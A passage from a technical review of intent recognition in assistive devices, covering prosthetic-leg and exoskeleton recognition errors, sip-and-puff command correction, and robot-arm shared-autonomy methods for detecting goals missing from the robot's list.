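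One of the three compensating strategies almost doubled the activity of a muscle at the side of the hip while the leg swung forward. Such extra effort defeats the purpose of a device meant to save energy, and the wearer makes it on every stride. If the device erred on 5 per cent of strides, a wearer who braced for the next error would lose some or all of the benefit on the other 95 per cent as well.

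Wu and Stirling interpret the compensation as preparation for further errors and possibly as a loss of trust. They recommend keeping error rates below 5 to 7 per cent and letting new users practise where errors are rare. The threshold would need to be lower for errors that affect stability, such as a push at the wrong moment. But too little practice may explain some of the compensation. Participants trained for only 15 minutes, and Wu and Stirling cite an estimate that people may need up to 109 minutes to adapt fully to a different ankle exoskeleton. Each trial was short, so nobody knows how long an exoskeleton must work correctly before its wearer stops compensating.

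When a device reads muscle signals, a wearer's compensation for its errors could also lead to more errors, because the muscles would no longer behave as they did when the recogniser learned from them. These experiments could not test this because the ankle exoskeleton did not choose its actions from muscle signals.

### Signals that drift

Liu and colleagues list human adaptation among several causes of changing muscle signals. Electrodes shift when the wearer removes and refits the prosthesis, sweat changes how well the skin conducts, and muscles tire. A recogniser trained in the morning can be noticeably worse by the afternoon. Frequent retraining by hand would help but take too much of the wearer's time.

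Their alternative is a recogniser that retrains itself on its own confident decisions. It measures confidence by the entropy of its belief over the five modes:

$$E = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k$$

If the entropy $E$ is low enough, the program treats the chosen mode as correct and adds the example to its training data. Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6, where complete uncertainty across the five modes would give 1.61. If the program assigns a probability of 0.90 to one mode and splits the rest evenly among the other four, $E$ is 0.46 and it keeps the example. With 0.80 on one mode and the rest split evenly, $E$ is 0.78 and it discards the example. But if the remaining 0.20 all goes to one other mode, $E$ is only 0.50 and the program keeps the example, although the chance of error is the same.

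The researchers tested the method live on one man with an above-knee amputation, who did not know when the recogniser was adapting. He alternated between ten trials with adaptation and ten without. Halfway through, he took the prosthesis off and put it back on, and the researchers raised the room temperature from 19 to 23 degrees.

| | With adaptation | Without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steady steps before the break | 93.5–95.2% | 93.5–95.2% |
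| Accuracy on steady steps in the last trial | 94.3% | 82.4% |
| Missed transitions, all trials | 2 | 7 |
| Times the man felt unstable | 0 | 4 |

All four moments of instability came after the break, three while descending stairs and one while descending a ramp. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because it shows that adaptation prevented errors the wearer could feel. Even so, recovery took about 25 minutes of walking, and both transitions missed with adaptation came in the first trial after the break. A method that learns from walking can't prevent errors in the first steps after someone puts the leg back on. The results come from one person on one day.

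Over weeks, the method could also reinforce its own errors. A confident wrong decision enters the training data under the wrong label, so the method's accuracy over time depends on how often confident decisions are right. Wang and colleagues add that mechanical sensors mainly register the movement of the prosthesis rather than the wearer's intention. A leg wrongly in stair mode would lift the foot high, the sensors would record a high lift, and the program could store it as an example of stair climbing. This would be a form of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The live test was too short to show whether this would happen. Liu and colleagues also warn that daily life consists mostly of level walking, so that mode would gradually dominate the training data.

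### Detecting errors from the wearer's reactions

One way to break such a loop would be to learn from the wearer when the device has made a mistake. When something unexpected happens, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. In *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit* (2022), Tacca, Nassour and colleagues looked for this response in people wearing an inflatable sleeve that helps bend the elbow. A classifier distinguished unexpected movements of the sleeve from expected ones with an average accuracy of 76.6 per cent.

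A detector that is right 76.6 per cent of the time is not accurate enough to operate an emergency brake. Suppose a leg makes an error on 5 per cent of steps, and the detector is equally accurate on good and bad steps. In 1,000 steps it would catch 38 of the 50 errors and raise 222 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. The brain's response also comes after the unexpected movement has begun, when the wearer's weight may already be on the leg. Walking would probably make the brain signals noisier than they are in an elbow task.

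Brain signals also had no clear advantage over simpler measurements. Tacca and colleagues detected unexpected movements with an accuracy of 77.5 per cent from the motion of the arm and 68.7 per cent from muscle activity. Any of these signals may be more useful for keeping doubtful examples out of an adaptive recogniser's training data, which Tacca and colleagues did not test. A delay of a few seconds would do no harm there, and a false alarm would waste only one example.

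### Outside the laboratory

All of these experiments took place in laboratories, many on treadmills. The exoskeleton studies excluded anyone who used a walking aid, and participants in the 22-person study averaged 25 years old. Only three people with amputations felt the effects of recognition errors through a powered leg in Huang's 2015 study and Liu and colleagues' live test. The results show that an error's timing and duration matter, but they don't show how often someone would stumble at home. Ahkami and colleagues conclude that recognition from muscle signals is not yet ready for widespread use in take-home devices. Their own recogniser had no mode for standing still, which any wearer would need.

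Tucker and colleagues regard safety mechanisms as critical for getting powered legs approved for real-world use. Deliberate errors could help test those mechanisms. A manufacturer could switch a finished leg to the wrong mode in every gait phase, as Huang's group did, and check whether its limits on torque or work keep the wearer stable. This would show what happens when the recogniser is wrong, which an accuracy score does not measure.

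Commercial legs have so far not used muscle signals. According to Ahkami and colleagues, they rely mainly on mechanical sensors, and one powered knee uses fixed rules to detect changes in terrain. Hu and colleagues reported in 2018 that most control systems for assistive leg devices still required the wearer to signal a change of activity, either with a key fob or with an unnatural movement such as bouncing on the leg. The device then does not need to infer what the wearer wants, but the wearer has to do more work at every staircase, and the device can still register a signal the wearer did not mean to give.

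## A control interface that records a command the user did not mean

A device can misread its user before it estimates any goal. Some people who cannot use a joystick steer by sipping and puffing on a tube, with hard and soft puffs giving different commands. Someone who is tired may aim for a hard puff and produce a soft one. An intent model like the ones described so far would treat the soft puff as the user's choice and update its estimate of the user's goal to match.

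*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) gives several reasons why people who control a robot through a sip-and-puff tube often issue commands they did not mean. The same breath controls both movement and mode switching, breathing is hard to regulate precisely, and saliva collects in the straw. The paper also reports a pilot that compared the tube with a joystick and a head array (switches that the user presses with the head). When the joystick and head array were restricted to the few commands the tube offers, people did worse with them, and their performance became similar to that with the tube. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having so few commands, whichever part of the body produces them.

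### From the measured breath back to the intended action

Gopinath and colleagues separate three things that most systems treat as one. The *task-level action* $a$ is what the user wants the device to do next, such as move forward. The *intended interface action* $\phi_i$ is the breath the user means to produce, and the *measured interface action* $\phi_m$ is the breath the sensor registers. The user can go wrong twice, by choosing the wrong breath for the action or by producing a different breath from the one chosen. The probability of each task-level action, given the measured breath, is

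$$p(a \mid \phi_m) \propto \sum_{s} p(a \mid s)\,p(s)\left[\sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\,p(\phi_i \mid a)\right]$$

The sum in brackets covers every way a user who wants $a$ could end up producing $\phi_m$. The term $p(\phi_i \mid a)$ covers errors of choice, and $p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)$ covers errors of execution. The part before the brackets is the probability that the user would want $a$ at this moment, where $s$ stands for the user's goals and beliefs.

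Suppose a user puffs to move a wheelchair forward and sips to stop it. The chair keeps rolling between commands, and each further puff speeds it up. When the user wants to stop, they puff by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of their sips register as puffs. If puffs always register correctly, the chair receives "forward" instead of "stop" with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 per cent.

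The next table shows how this personal error rate affects what the robot can infer from a measured "forward", assuming that a user who wants to go forward never makes a mistake. Each column uses a different probability, before any command is measured, that the user wants to stop. That probability might be 50 per cent in an open hallway and 95 per cent at a kerb.

| How often "stop" comes out as "forward" | Probability the user meant "stop", if 50% likely beforehand | If 80% likely beforehand | If 95% likely beforehand |
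|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

At the kerb, the same puff most likely means "forward" from the first user and "stop" from the third. A device that assumed a 10 per cent error rate for everyone would favour "stop" for both, and would usually be wrong about the first. The 50 per cent column shows that the error rate alone never justifies overturning a command here. The device also needs an expectation about what the user wants, and that expectation may be wrong.

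### Learning one person's errors

Gopinath and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. To learn $p(\phi_i \mid a)$, they taught participants which breath produces which action, then showed them pictures of actions and gave them five seconds to select the right breath. Participants repeated the training and the test until they reached a minimum standard. To learn $p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)$, they displayed the name of a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and recorded the breath the participant produced. Participants again had five seconds to respond, and they received no feedback.

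They describe no such test for the remaining distribution, the user's policy $p(a \mid s)$. In their experiment, it seems to have come from the task, because the path was fixed in advance and they knew the fewest mode switches it required. A wheelchair used at home would have to estimate where its user was going.

A user's personal error rate also takes many prompts to measure. If a user makes two errors in 20 prompts, the estimate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent, which covers every row of the table. The rate may rise as the user tires, and Gopinath and colleagues plan to model fatigue.

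### Blocking a command or replacing it

The software finds the most probable task-level action and looks up the breath that should produce it. If the sensor measured that breath, the command goes through. If it measured a different one, the software intervenes only when the entropy of its belief is below a threshold. *Filtered* assistance then blocks the command, while *corrective* assistance replaces it with the inferred one. In the wheelchair example, blocking a mistaken puff would keep the chair from speeding up but leave it rolling towards the kerb. Correcting the puff would stop the chair.

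An entropy threshold doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. With a threshold of 0.7 bits, the device would correct the third user at the kerb, where a belief of 0.85 has an entropy of 0.61 bits, but not the second, for whom the belief is 0.66 and the entropy 0.93 bits. If rolling off the kerb were ten times as bad as stopping needlessly, the chair should stop whenever the probability of "stop" exceeded 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which means stopping at the kerb for all three users.

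Ten people tested both kinds of assistance with a sip-and-puff tube. Gopinath and colleagues do not say whether any had a motor impairment. Participants steered a simulated robot, shown as a point on a screen, along a set path and turned it to a target angle at one corner. They could control only one direction of movement or the rotation at a time. Two of the four breath commands moved the robot and the other two switched modes. Each person did 12 trials without assistance, 12 with filtering and 12 with correction, each lasting at most 50 seconds.

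With correction, participants finished fastest, completed significantly more trials and reported a significantly lower workload. Filtering was slower than no assistance. The robot had three modes arranged in a circle, so two switches the wrong way had the same effect as one the right way. Without assistance, someone who kept switching the wrong way soon reached the right mode, whereas the filter blocked every wrong switch. Both kinds of assistance kept successful trials to the minimum of five mode switches, while unassisted participants used up to three times as many. Participants still rated filtering as easier to use than no assistance.

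Correction also performed best in simulation, but both kinds of assistance lost much of their advantage when the simulated user often chose the wrong breath for an action. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that users need proper training in what each breath does.

### Fitting the rationality parameter to each user

A less detailed way to personalise a device is to fit $\beta$, the consistency parameter in the noisy-rational model. In 2018, Jain and Argall used one value for everyone but planned to fit it to each user later. Jain (2019) did this in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*. Each participant steered a robot arm through a training task with known goals, and the program chose the $\beta$ that gave the lowest log-loss in predicting those goals.

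The study had 24 participants without motor impairments and six potential users of such arms, four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff tube. Predictions made with a person's own $\beta$ had a significantly lower log-loss than predictions made with other participants' values (p < 0.001). This supports personal fitting, though a harder test would have compared it with a single value fitted to the whole group. Jain found higher values of $\beta$ for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users, so if the other participants' values included those of people using the other interface, some of the gain may come from differences between interfaces rather than between people.

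For the six people with impairments, however, the joystick signals were often harder to interpret. Jain suggests that limited finger movement or hand tremor made them noisier. An interface that can carry more information may therefore give the device less information about what a particular person wants. Only three of these people used each interface, so the result is a reason to test each user but doesn't establish a general rule.

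A fitted $\beta$ cannot accurately describe errors that are equally likely whatever their consequences, such as a slip of the breath, because the noisy-rational model makes more harmful mistakes rarer. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and "forward" is worth one unit less than "stop" in a hallway but five units less at a kerb. The model then gives a user who wants to stop a 27 per cent chance of producing "forward" in the hallway and only 0.7 per cent at the kerb. If 10 per cent of the user's sips register as puffs, however, that rate will be the same in both places. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* reports that a fitted $\beta$ can approximate many known systematic biases, so the simpler model may often be good enough. It is least suitable where one confusion is both common and dangerous.

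### Sensible commands based on a false idea of the device

Even when an interface records the input the user intended, the robot can infer the wrong goal. Suppose a robot arm faces its user, who assumes that pushing the joystick left moves the gripper to the user's left, when it actually moves the gripper to the user's right. If the cup is on the user's left and the tissues are on the right, a user who wants the cup keeps pushing the joystick left, which moves the gripper towards the tissues.

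With the earlier likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, the device assigns a probability of 0.89 to the tissues after three such pushes if its model assumes that the user understands the controls. If its model accounted for the user's mistake, it would assign that probability to the cup. Lowering $\beta$ would only make the device reach the wrong conclusion more slowly.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, propose to learn the user's idea of how the device moves. Their program watches the user attempt tasks whose goals it knows, and fits the rules of motion under which the user's commands would make the most sense. When the user later gives a command $u$ in situation $x$, the program carries out the action

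$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{user}}(\cdot \mid x, u)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid x, a)\big)$$

Here $T_{\text{user}}$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes the user expects from the command, and $T_{\text{real}}$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes each action would actually have. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. When the user pushes left in the example, the program sends the command that moves the gripper to the user's left.

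The user's goals must be known, because someone who wants the cup but wrongly thinks the controls are reversed gives the same commands as someone who wants the tissues and understands the controls. The program also needs data from several tasks, because any behaviour on a single task could be explained by supposing that the user thinks every command leads straight to the target.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated users moving around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled direction buttons. A standard method for learning what someone values from their behaviour inferred the wrong values when it assumed that the users knew what the buttons did. It inferred accurate values when it used the users' own beliefs about the buttons. A method that learned the values and the false beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Another simulated user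 ignored inertia and kept overshooting the target. An intent model that assumed the user understood inertia could easily interpret the overshooting as repeated changes of mind.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played 45 games with the program translating their commands and 45 without. Their unassisted play best fit the physics of a slower game, as if they underestimated gravity. Translation significantly increased successful landings and decreased crashes. But the spacecraft also moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the translation helped than that the program correctly inferred the players' beliefs.

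### When correction overrides a deliberate command

Participants in these studies did not generally feel that a device that changed their commands took control away from them. On a seven-point scale, the *Lunar Lander* players' agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 without translation to 5.25 with it. Gopinath and colleagues' participants strongly preferred correction to the alternatives. People whose body or interface distorts their commands also lose control when a device carries out the measured command exactly.

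Gopinath and colleagues' experiment could not show what happens when someone deliberately gives an unusual command, because the researchers set the path and asked participants to use as few mode switches as possible. The wheelchair example illustrates the trade-off between correcting mistakes and overriding deliberate commands. In 100 approaches to the kerb, the user wants to stop 95 times and go forward 5 times. With a 30 per cent error rate, about 28 or 29 of the recorded "forward" commands are mistakes and 5 are deliberate. Changing them all to "stop" helps far more often than it hurts, but it overrides the user every time they want to go forward. With a 2 per cent error rate, there are about 2 mistakes and 5 deliberate commands, so correction would do more harm than good unless a missed stop were much worse than a needless one.

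Repeating the command could help the user get it past the filter. If slips are independent, the probability that the user with the 30 per cent error rate meant "stop" falls from 0.85 after one puff to 0.63 after two and 0.34 after three. Gopinath and colleagues' formula treats each command separately, which may be why their filter repeatedly blocked the same mode switch. Combining evidence from repeated commands would help with slips but not with false beliefs about the controls, because someone who thinks a puff means "stop" will also puff three times as the chair speeds up.

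Reddy and colleagues' translation has an advantage here because it does not depend on a prediction of where the user will go. It translates commands for a detour in the same way as commands for the direct route. However, it assumes that the user's idea of how the device works stays the same. If the user with the reversed joystick learned how it really works, continued translation would turn correct commands into wrong ones.

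In their 2020 version, Gopinath and colleagues recommend filtering for practice, because users can learn the right commands when wrong ones have no effect. They recommend correction where success matters more, such as crossing a street in a powered wheelchair. Correction would help a user whose breath fails halfway across. But the user may also see a car that the sensors have missed and give a command that doesn't fit any planned route, which the system might wrongly correct. The case for correction is stronger on a familiar route at home, when the user's error rate is high and well measured and the user can easily undo a wrong correction.

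## A user who wants something the robot has no model of

A robot arm has two goals on its list, a cup and a box of tissues, and its user is steering towards the sink. Each command fits both goals badly, with a likelihood of 0.02 for the cup and 0.01 for the tissues, as in the earlier example of a user who wants neither object. Because the cup fits each command twice as well as the tissues do, the probability the robot assigns to the cup rises to 0.89 after three commands.

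The products for the two goals add up to only 0.0000045 before the program scales the beliefs to add up to one, compared with 0.12 when the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.3. A total about 27,000 times smaller is strong evidence that the list is missing something, but the scaling discards that evidence.

A simple fix is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose a user who wants something else gives each of ten commands with probability 0.1, and that the starting probabilities are 0.05 for "something else" and 0.475 each for the cup and tissues.

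| Commands towards the sink | Belief in the cup, two goals only | Belief in the cup, longer list | Belief in "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The extra entry makes almost no difference to a user who wants the cup. After three commands with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, the belief in "something else" is 0.0004. But the designer has to guess how people behave when they want something unlisted, and the entry doesn't give the arm a target to move toward.

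### Measuring how well the best goal fits

Zurek and colleagues built a system called CASA, for "confidence-aware shared autonomy", that measures the fit directly. Instead of fixing $\beta$, the consistency parameter in the noisy-rational model, it estimates a separate value for each listed goal $g$:

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{tk}{2\,\big(\lambda + C_g(\text{so far}) + C_g^*(\text{rest}) - C_g^*(\text{whole})\big)}$$

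Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far and $k$ is the number of directions in which the user can command the arm. $C_g(\text{so far})$ is the cost of the movement so far, $C_g^*(\text{rest})$ is the lowest cost of finishing from here, and $C_g^*(\text{whole})$ is the lowest cost of the whole task. The three costs measure the detour the user has made if $g$ is the goal, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's memory-based predictor. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate finite when there is no detour. The numerator includes $t$ because small mistakes add up over time even when the user's goal is listed.

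CASA blends the user's command with the robot's plan for the most likely goal. The user's command gets a weight of $1/\hat\beta$, or full control if $\hat\beta$ is below 1. Suppose the tissues are 30 cm to the right of the starting point, the cup is 30 cm to the right and 40 cm forward, and the sink is to the left. The cost function is path length in centimetres, $\lambda$ is 1, $k$ is 3, and ten time steps have passed. If the user has moved 20 cm straight towards the cup, the detour is zero, $\hat\beta$ is 15 and the user's weight is 0.07. If the user has moved 20 cm towards the sink instead, the detour is 34 cm for the cup and 40 cm for the tissues. The cup is the more likely of the two, but its $\hat\beta$ is only 0.43, so the user keeps full control. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the robot would have given the cup a probability of 0.997 after the same movement, although the user was moving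 away from it.

The cut-off at 1 depends on how the programmer scales the costs. If the programmer measured the paths in metres and left $\lambda$ at 1, $\hat\beta$ for the user heading to the sink would be 11, and the robot would take 91 per cent of the control. The programmer has to choose a scale that puts ordinary clumsiness and an unknown goal on different sides of the cut-off.

If $\hat\beta$ is below a threshold for every listed goal, CASA treats the user's intent as missing from the list and prompts the user for demonstrations. It uses them to learn a cost function, which scores movements by how well they carry out the new task, and adds the function to the list. Because CASA represents every intent as a cost function, it can add skills such as pouring as well as new places to reach.

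Zurek and colleagues first tried this in a case study with a simulated seven-jointed arm that had two listed goals. Along an ideal path to a third, unlisted goal, the belief in one listed goal quickly rose to 1, and a rule based on belief would have cut the user's control to zero. CASA's estimates stayed low enough to leave the user in full control. Standard policy blending, which gives the robot more weight as it nears the predicted goal, took over when the path passed a listed goal.

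Eleven people then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. When they reached for a listed goal, CASA needed fewer key presses than unassisted control and did about as well as policy blending. When they reached for an unlisted goal or poured from a cup, policy blending required significantly more key presses than CASA (p = 0.0005) and led to larger errors (p = 0.005). On these tasks, CASA was almost indistinguishable from no assistance, as it should have been. After five demonstrations of each task, it reduced key presses below the unassisted level.

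Smoothness was a misleading measure in this study. Policy blending produced the smoothest movements in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring at all. On the unlisted tasks, participants gave every method low scores for understanding and usefulness, except CASA after it had learned the task. Users therefore don't find it helpful when a robot hands back control, even though this prevents harm.

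### Preferences the robot cannot represent

CASA's central idea came from work on a related problem, in which the robot knows the task but not everything the user cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue that robots usually infer which of their hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. Suppose an arm carrying coffee can learn how close to the table its user wants it to move, but its model doesn't include keeping the cup upright. When the user pushes the arm to straighten the cup, the push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot infers that the user wants it closer to the table.

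To detect this, the program compares the user's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. If someone pushes almost straight down with 10.5 newtons when 10 would have been enough, the difference is about 10. If someone straightens the cup with 10 newtons and the arm drops only as far as a 2-newton push would have lowered it, the difference is 96, so the estimate is about a ninth as large. The program converts the estimate into a probability that the push was about something it can represent, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

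In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot with a fixed $\beta$ learned a false preference about the table from such pushes, and its movements began to oscillate. The version that estimated $\beta$ mostly avoided learning the false preference, but it did not learn to keep the cup upright because it still had no way to represent that.

Twelve people also guided a real robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When distance from the laptop was one of the features the robot considered, one person's demonstration was enough to give the right preference a high $\beta$. Pooling all twelve people's demonstrations lowered the estimate slightly because some were imprecise. This suggests a difficulty for the whole approach, because a low $\beta$ can come from either imprecise demonstrations or a missing feature.

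### Recognising a familiar task

A robot can also do without a list and help only when the user's behaviour resembles something it has seen before. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) takes this approach because people who use an assistive arm repeat many tasks every day, such as opening the fridge. The system, also called SARI, uses three neural networks. The first compresses the user's commands and the arm's positions so far into a short code for the task. The second uses this code and the arm's position to predict what the user would do next. The third, a discriminator, estimates whether the latest command is familiar, and its output sets how much weight the robot's action gets relative to the user's.

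To train the discriminator, the program makes examples of unfamiliar behaviour by adding random noise to recordings of familiar behaviour. Between sessions, it adds the latest recordings to the training data and retrains all three networks. The user is therefore in control when a task is new, and the robot gradually learns to help with it.

Jonnavittula and colleagues leave the robot's own actions out of the history so that the robot cannot use them as evidence for its own prediction. This removes the most direct form of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, but probably not all of it, because the history still contains the arm's positions, which depend partly on the robot's assistance.

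Ten people tested SARI on a real robot arm. For two objects the robot already knew, a notepad and a roll of tape, SARI saved about as much effort as policy blending that was given a list of both. Jonnavittula and colleagues also show a user of the list-based method trying to open a drawer beside the notepad, which was not on the list. The user's first commands fitted either goal, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the notepad. The user and the robot became deadlocked, with the user pushing towards the drawer and the robot pulling towards the notepad. SARI returned control to the user during the first attempts at the drawer, and after six repetitions it significantly reduced the time people spent steering.

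### When a poor fit means something else

All three methods treat a poor fit as a sign that the user wants something the robot has no model of. But Zurek and colleagues warn that a very clumsy user with a listed goal can look like someone doing something new. The robot can also mistake a reach for an unlisted object for a reach for a listed one nearby. The table below applies CASA's formula to four users after ten time steps, with the settings from the sink example. The third user's hand has travelled 36 cm to reach a point 20 cm along the straight line to the cup. The fourth user's hand has moved 20 cm straight towards an unlisted jug that stands 14 cm from the cup.

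| User | Detour if the cup were the goal | $\hat\beta$ for the cup | User's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, wants the cup | 0 cm | 15 | 0.07 |
| Skilled, wants the sink | 34 cm | 0.43 | 1 |
| Clumsy, wants the cup | 16 cm | 0.88 | 1 |
| Skilled, wants the jug | 1 cm | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The clumsy user gets no help with a goal the robot has a model of, while the user who wants the jug has to fight the robot for control. Moving the cut-off to help one of them makes things worse for the other. Measuring each person's errors separately, as Gopinath and colleagues did for breath commands, could help the clumsy user by showing how large a detour is normal for them. It would not help the user who wants the jug, because their movement fits the cup well by any standard.

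Jonnavittula and colleagues analyse the nearby-goal problem mathematically. If the robot is fully convinced that the user wants the old goal, its pull and the user's balance at a point between the two goals. The arm's distance from the new goal is then at most the robot's maximum weight times the distance between the goals. If the discriminator is less than fully convinced, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha]\;\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_H^2}\;|g^* - g|$$

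The old goal is $g$ and the new one is $g^*$. The spread of the user's past commands is $\sigma_D$, and the spread of their present ones is $\sigma_H$. The robot's average weight, $\mathbb{E}[\alpha]$, falls rapidly as the goals get farther apart. The next table uses a maximum robot weight of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1 metres for both sets of commands.

| Distance between the old and new goals | Limit on the arm's final error |
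|---|---|
| 5 cm | 3 cm |
| 10 cm | 6 cm |
| 20 cm | 12 cm |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.1 cm |

The worst case is a new goal that is close enough to a known one to look familiar but far enough away for the error to matter. In simulations, the errors closely matched the second limit and stayed below the first. The analysis assumes that the robot has learned the old task perfectly and that the user eases off as the arm approaches the new goal, so a user who kept pushing hard might do better.

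The formula also implies, oddly, that unsteady movement towards a new goal reduces the error, because the robot is less likely to mistake it for the old task. Precise movement in the earlier recordings also reduces the error, because the discriminator then classifies a narrower range of movement as familiar. A person whose tremor was present in all the recordings would have neither advantage.

Shared first steps can sometimes be helpful. In one test, a simulated user with increasing amounts of random error alternated between a familiar drawer and an unfamiliar cup. SARI continued to help with the drawer, and the cup often took less effort than it did without assistance. The two movements began the same way, so the robot's mistaken help was useful until the paths separated, and SARI then stopped assisting. Policy blending failed with the drawer and the notepad because it did not stop assisting.

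A second study by Jonnavittula and colleagues compared SARI with CASA on three kitchen tasks, with ten new participants. At first the robot knew only how to drop a lemon into a pan, while people tried to pour soup into it. Later it knew how to drop and pour, while people tried to stir. The researchers capped the weight given to the robot's actions at 0.6. CASA stayed close to this cap on both unfamiliar tasks and slowed people down. SARI gave the robot's actions significantly less weight, and nine of the ten participants preferred it.

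This result seems to contradict Zurek and colleagues' finding that CASA hands back control. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since all three involve bringing something to the same pan. CASA also had to judge the fit using cost functions learned from demonstrations, and its cut-off is sensitive to their scale. SARI's creators ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Neither study shows that a robot can reliably recognise unfamiliar tasks in general.

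SARI may also become less reliable as it learns more. In simulation, its error stayed roughly constant as the number of goals grew to 20, but its performance declined as it learned up to eight kitchen skills, partly because different skills passed through similar positions. A pilot with one disabled person who operates robot arms daily covered only tasks the robot already knew, so it did not test whether SARI would return control to the user when it should.

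### Finding the goals by camera

If the list of possible goals is the problem, the robot could make a new one whenever it takes an image of the table. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, VOSA, that does this with a depth camera on the arm's wrist. VOSA removes the table and background from the image and uses an object detector to count the remaining objects. A clustering algorithm then divides the visible points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal. VOSA needs no demonstrations or object names.

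Eighteen people compared VOSA with direct control and with the same assistance using a fixed list of goals. When the list was complete, VOSA came within about 10 per cent of the fixed-list version's time and was faster than direct control. In another task, people had to grasp an object that was missing from the fixed list, which contained only the two objects in front of it. VOSA required significantly less time and effort than the fixed-list version in this task. The table shows the task's average ratings on a seven-point scale.

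| | Direct control | Fixed list without the target | VOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recognised the objective | 2.44 | 2.05 | 5.05 |
| User felt in control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
| Robot was trustworthy | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Task was frustrating | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |

Nobody preferred the fixed list for this task, and one participant complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". People could finish only because the robot's weight never exceeded 0.8. But 38 per cent preferred direct control, and three of the eighteen participants preferred it in every task, including those where the robot's list was complete.

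VOSA would probably fail in the same way as the fixed-list version if its camera missed an object. Both use the same rules to choose a goal and to decide how much weight to give the robot's input, so VOSA would also pull towards the missed object's neighbours. Belsare and colleagues assume that the detector always counts the objects correctly, and they told the robot where users could put things down. A sink set into a worktop might be removed along with the background. VOSA treats even a visible object only as a point to reach for, so it cannot represent a user's wish to push the cup aside or wipe the table beneath it. The researchers suggest adding vision-language models, which might recognise more of these possibilities.

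*Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes GUIDER, the other camera-based system, which estimates both where a mobile robot's operator is driving and what they want to grasp. GUIDER spreads its estimate of the destination over a whole map instead of a list of destinations, giving more weight to areas that are near objects and lie in the direction of travel. When the robot arrives, GUIDER scans the scene and scores each object by how much it stands out, whether the gripper could hold it and how the arm is moving.

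These scores do not have to add up to one, which in principle avoids the sink problem. When the arm is moving slowly, the published settings raise an object's score only once the approaching gripper is within about 22 cm of it. If the user steered past everything towards the sink, all the scores could therefore fall together, and a controller could withhold help when that happened. Neither GUIDER study tested such a controller, since both only replayed recordings of people steering without intent-based help.

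In 25 simulated trials with five participants, GUIDER predicted the destination more steadily than an earlier method that used a list of four areas. After its first correct prediction, GUIDER was right for a median of 100 per cent of the remaining time, compared with 87 per cent for the earlier method. In one trial, participants tried to grasp a coffee can that was too large for the gripper, and the experimenters then told them to take some fruit instead. GUIDER identified the fruit 23.6 seconds before the grasp command, compared with 7.8 seconds for a method that predicted the arm's path.

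The gripper could not hold the can, so GUIDER's first scan ranked the fruit above it in all five trials. Some of the 23.6-second lead may therefore cover a period when participants still wanted the can, which would make the lead less impressive. A model that gives little weight to impossible goals will do badly when a user attempts one, which is when a warning would be useful. GUIDER also caps an object's score at 0.30 if the object barely stands out in the first scan, however directly the user reaches for it.

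*GUIDER* (2026) replayed 20 grasps that one operator had made with a real arm while preparing tea, fetching medicine and packing belongings. The true target was among the candidates every time. The system settled on it after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator tried to grasp it. It did worst with a tea bag among similar ones, predicting correctly for only 67 per cent of the remaining time.

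The candidates in this version are places within one metre of the camera where the gripper could take hold. The program ignores anything less than 1 to 3 cm above the table, depending on the scene, so it could miss a flat object such as a bank card. It also fixes the candidates at the start of each prediction, so something placed on the table during the reach does not become a goal. One task included pouring water, but the evaluation covered only grasping the container. The system had no candidate for where the user wanted to pour.

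### What conformal prediction can guarantee

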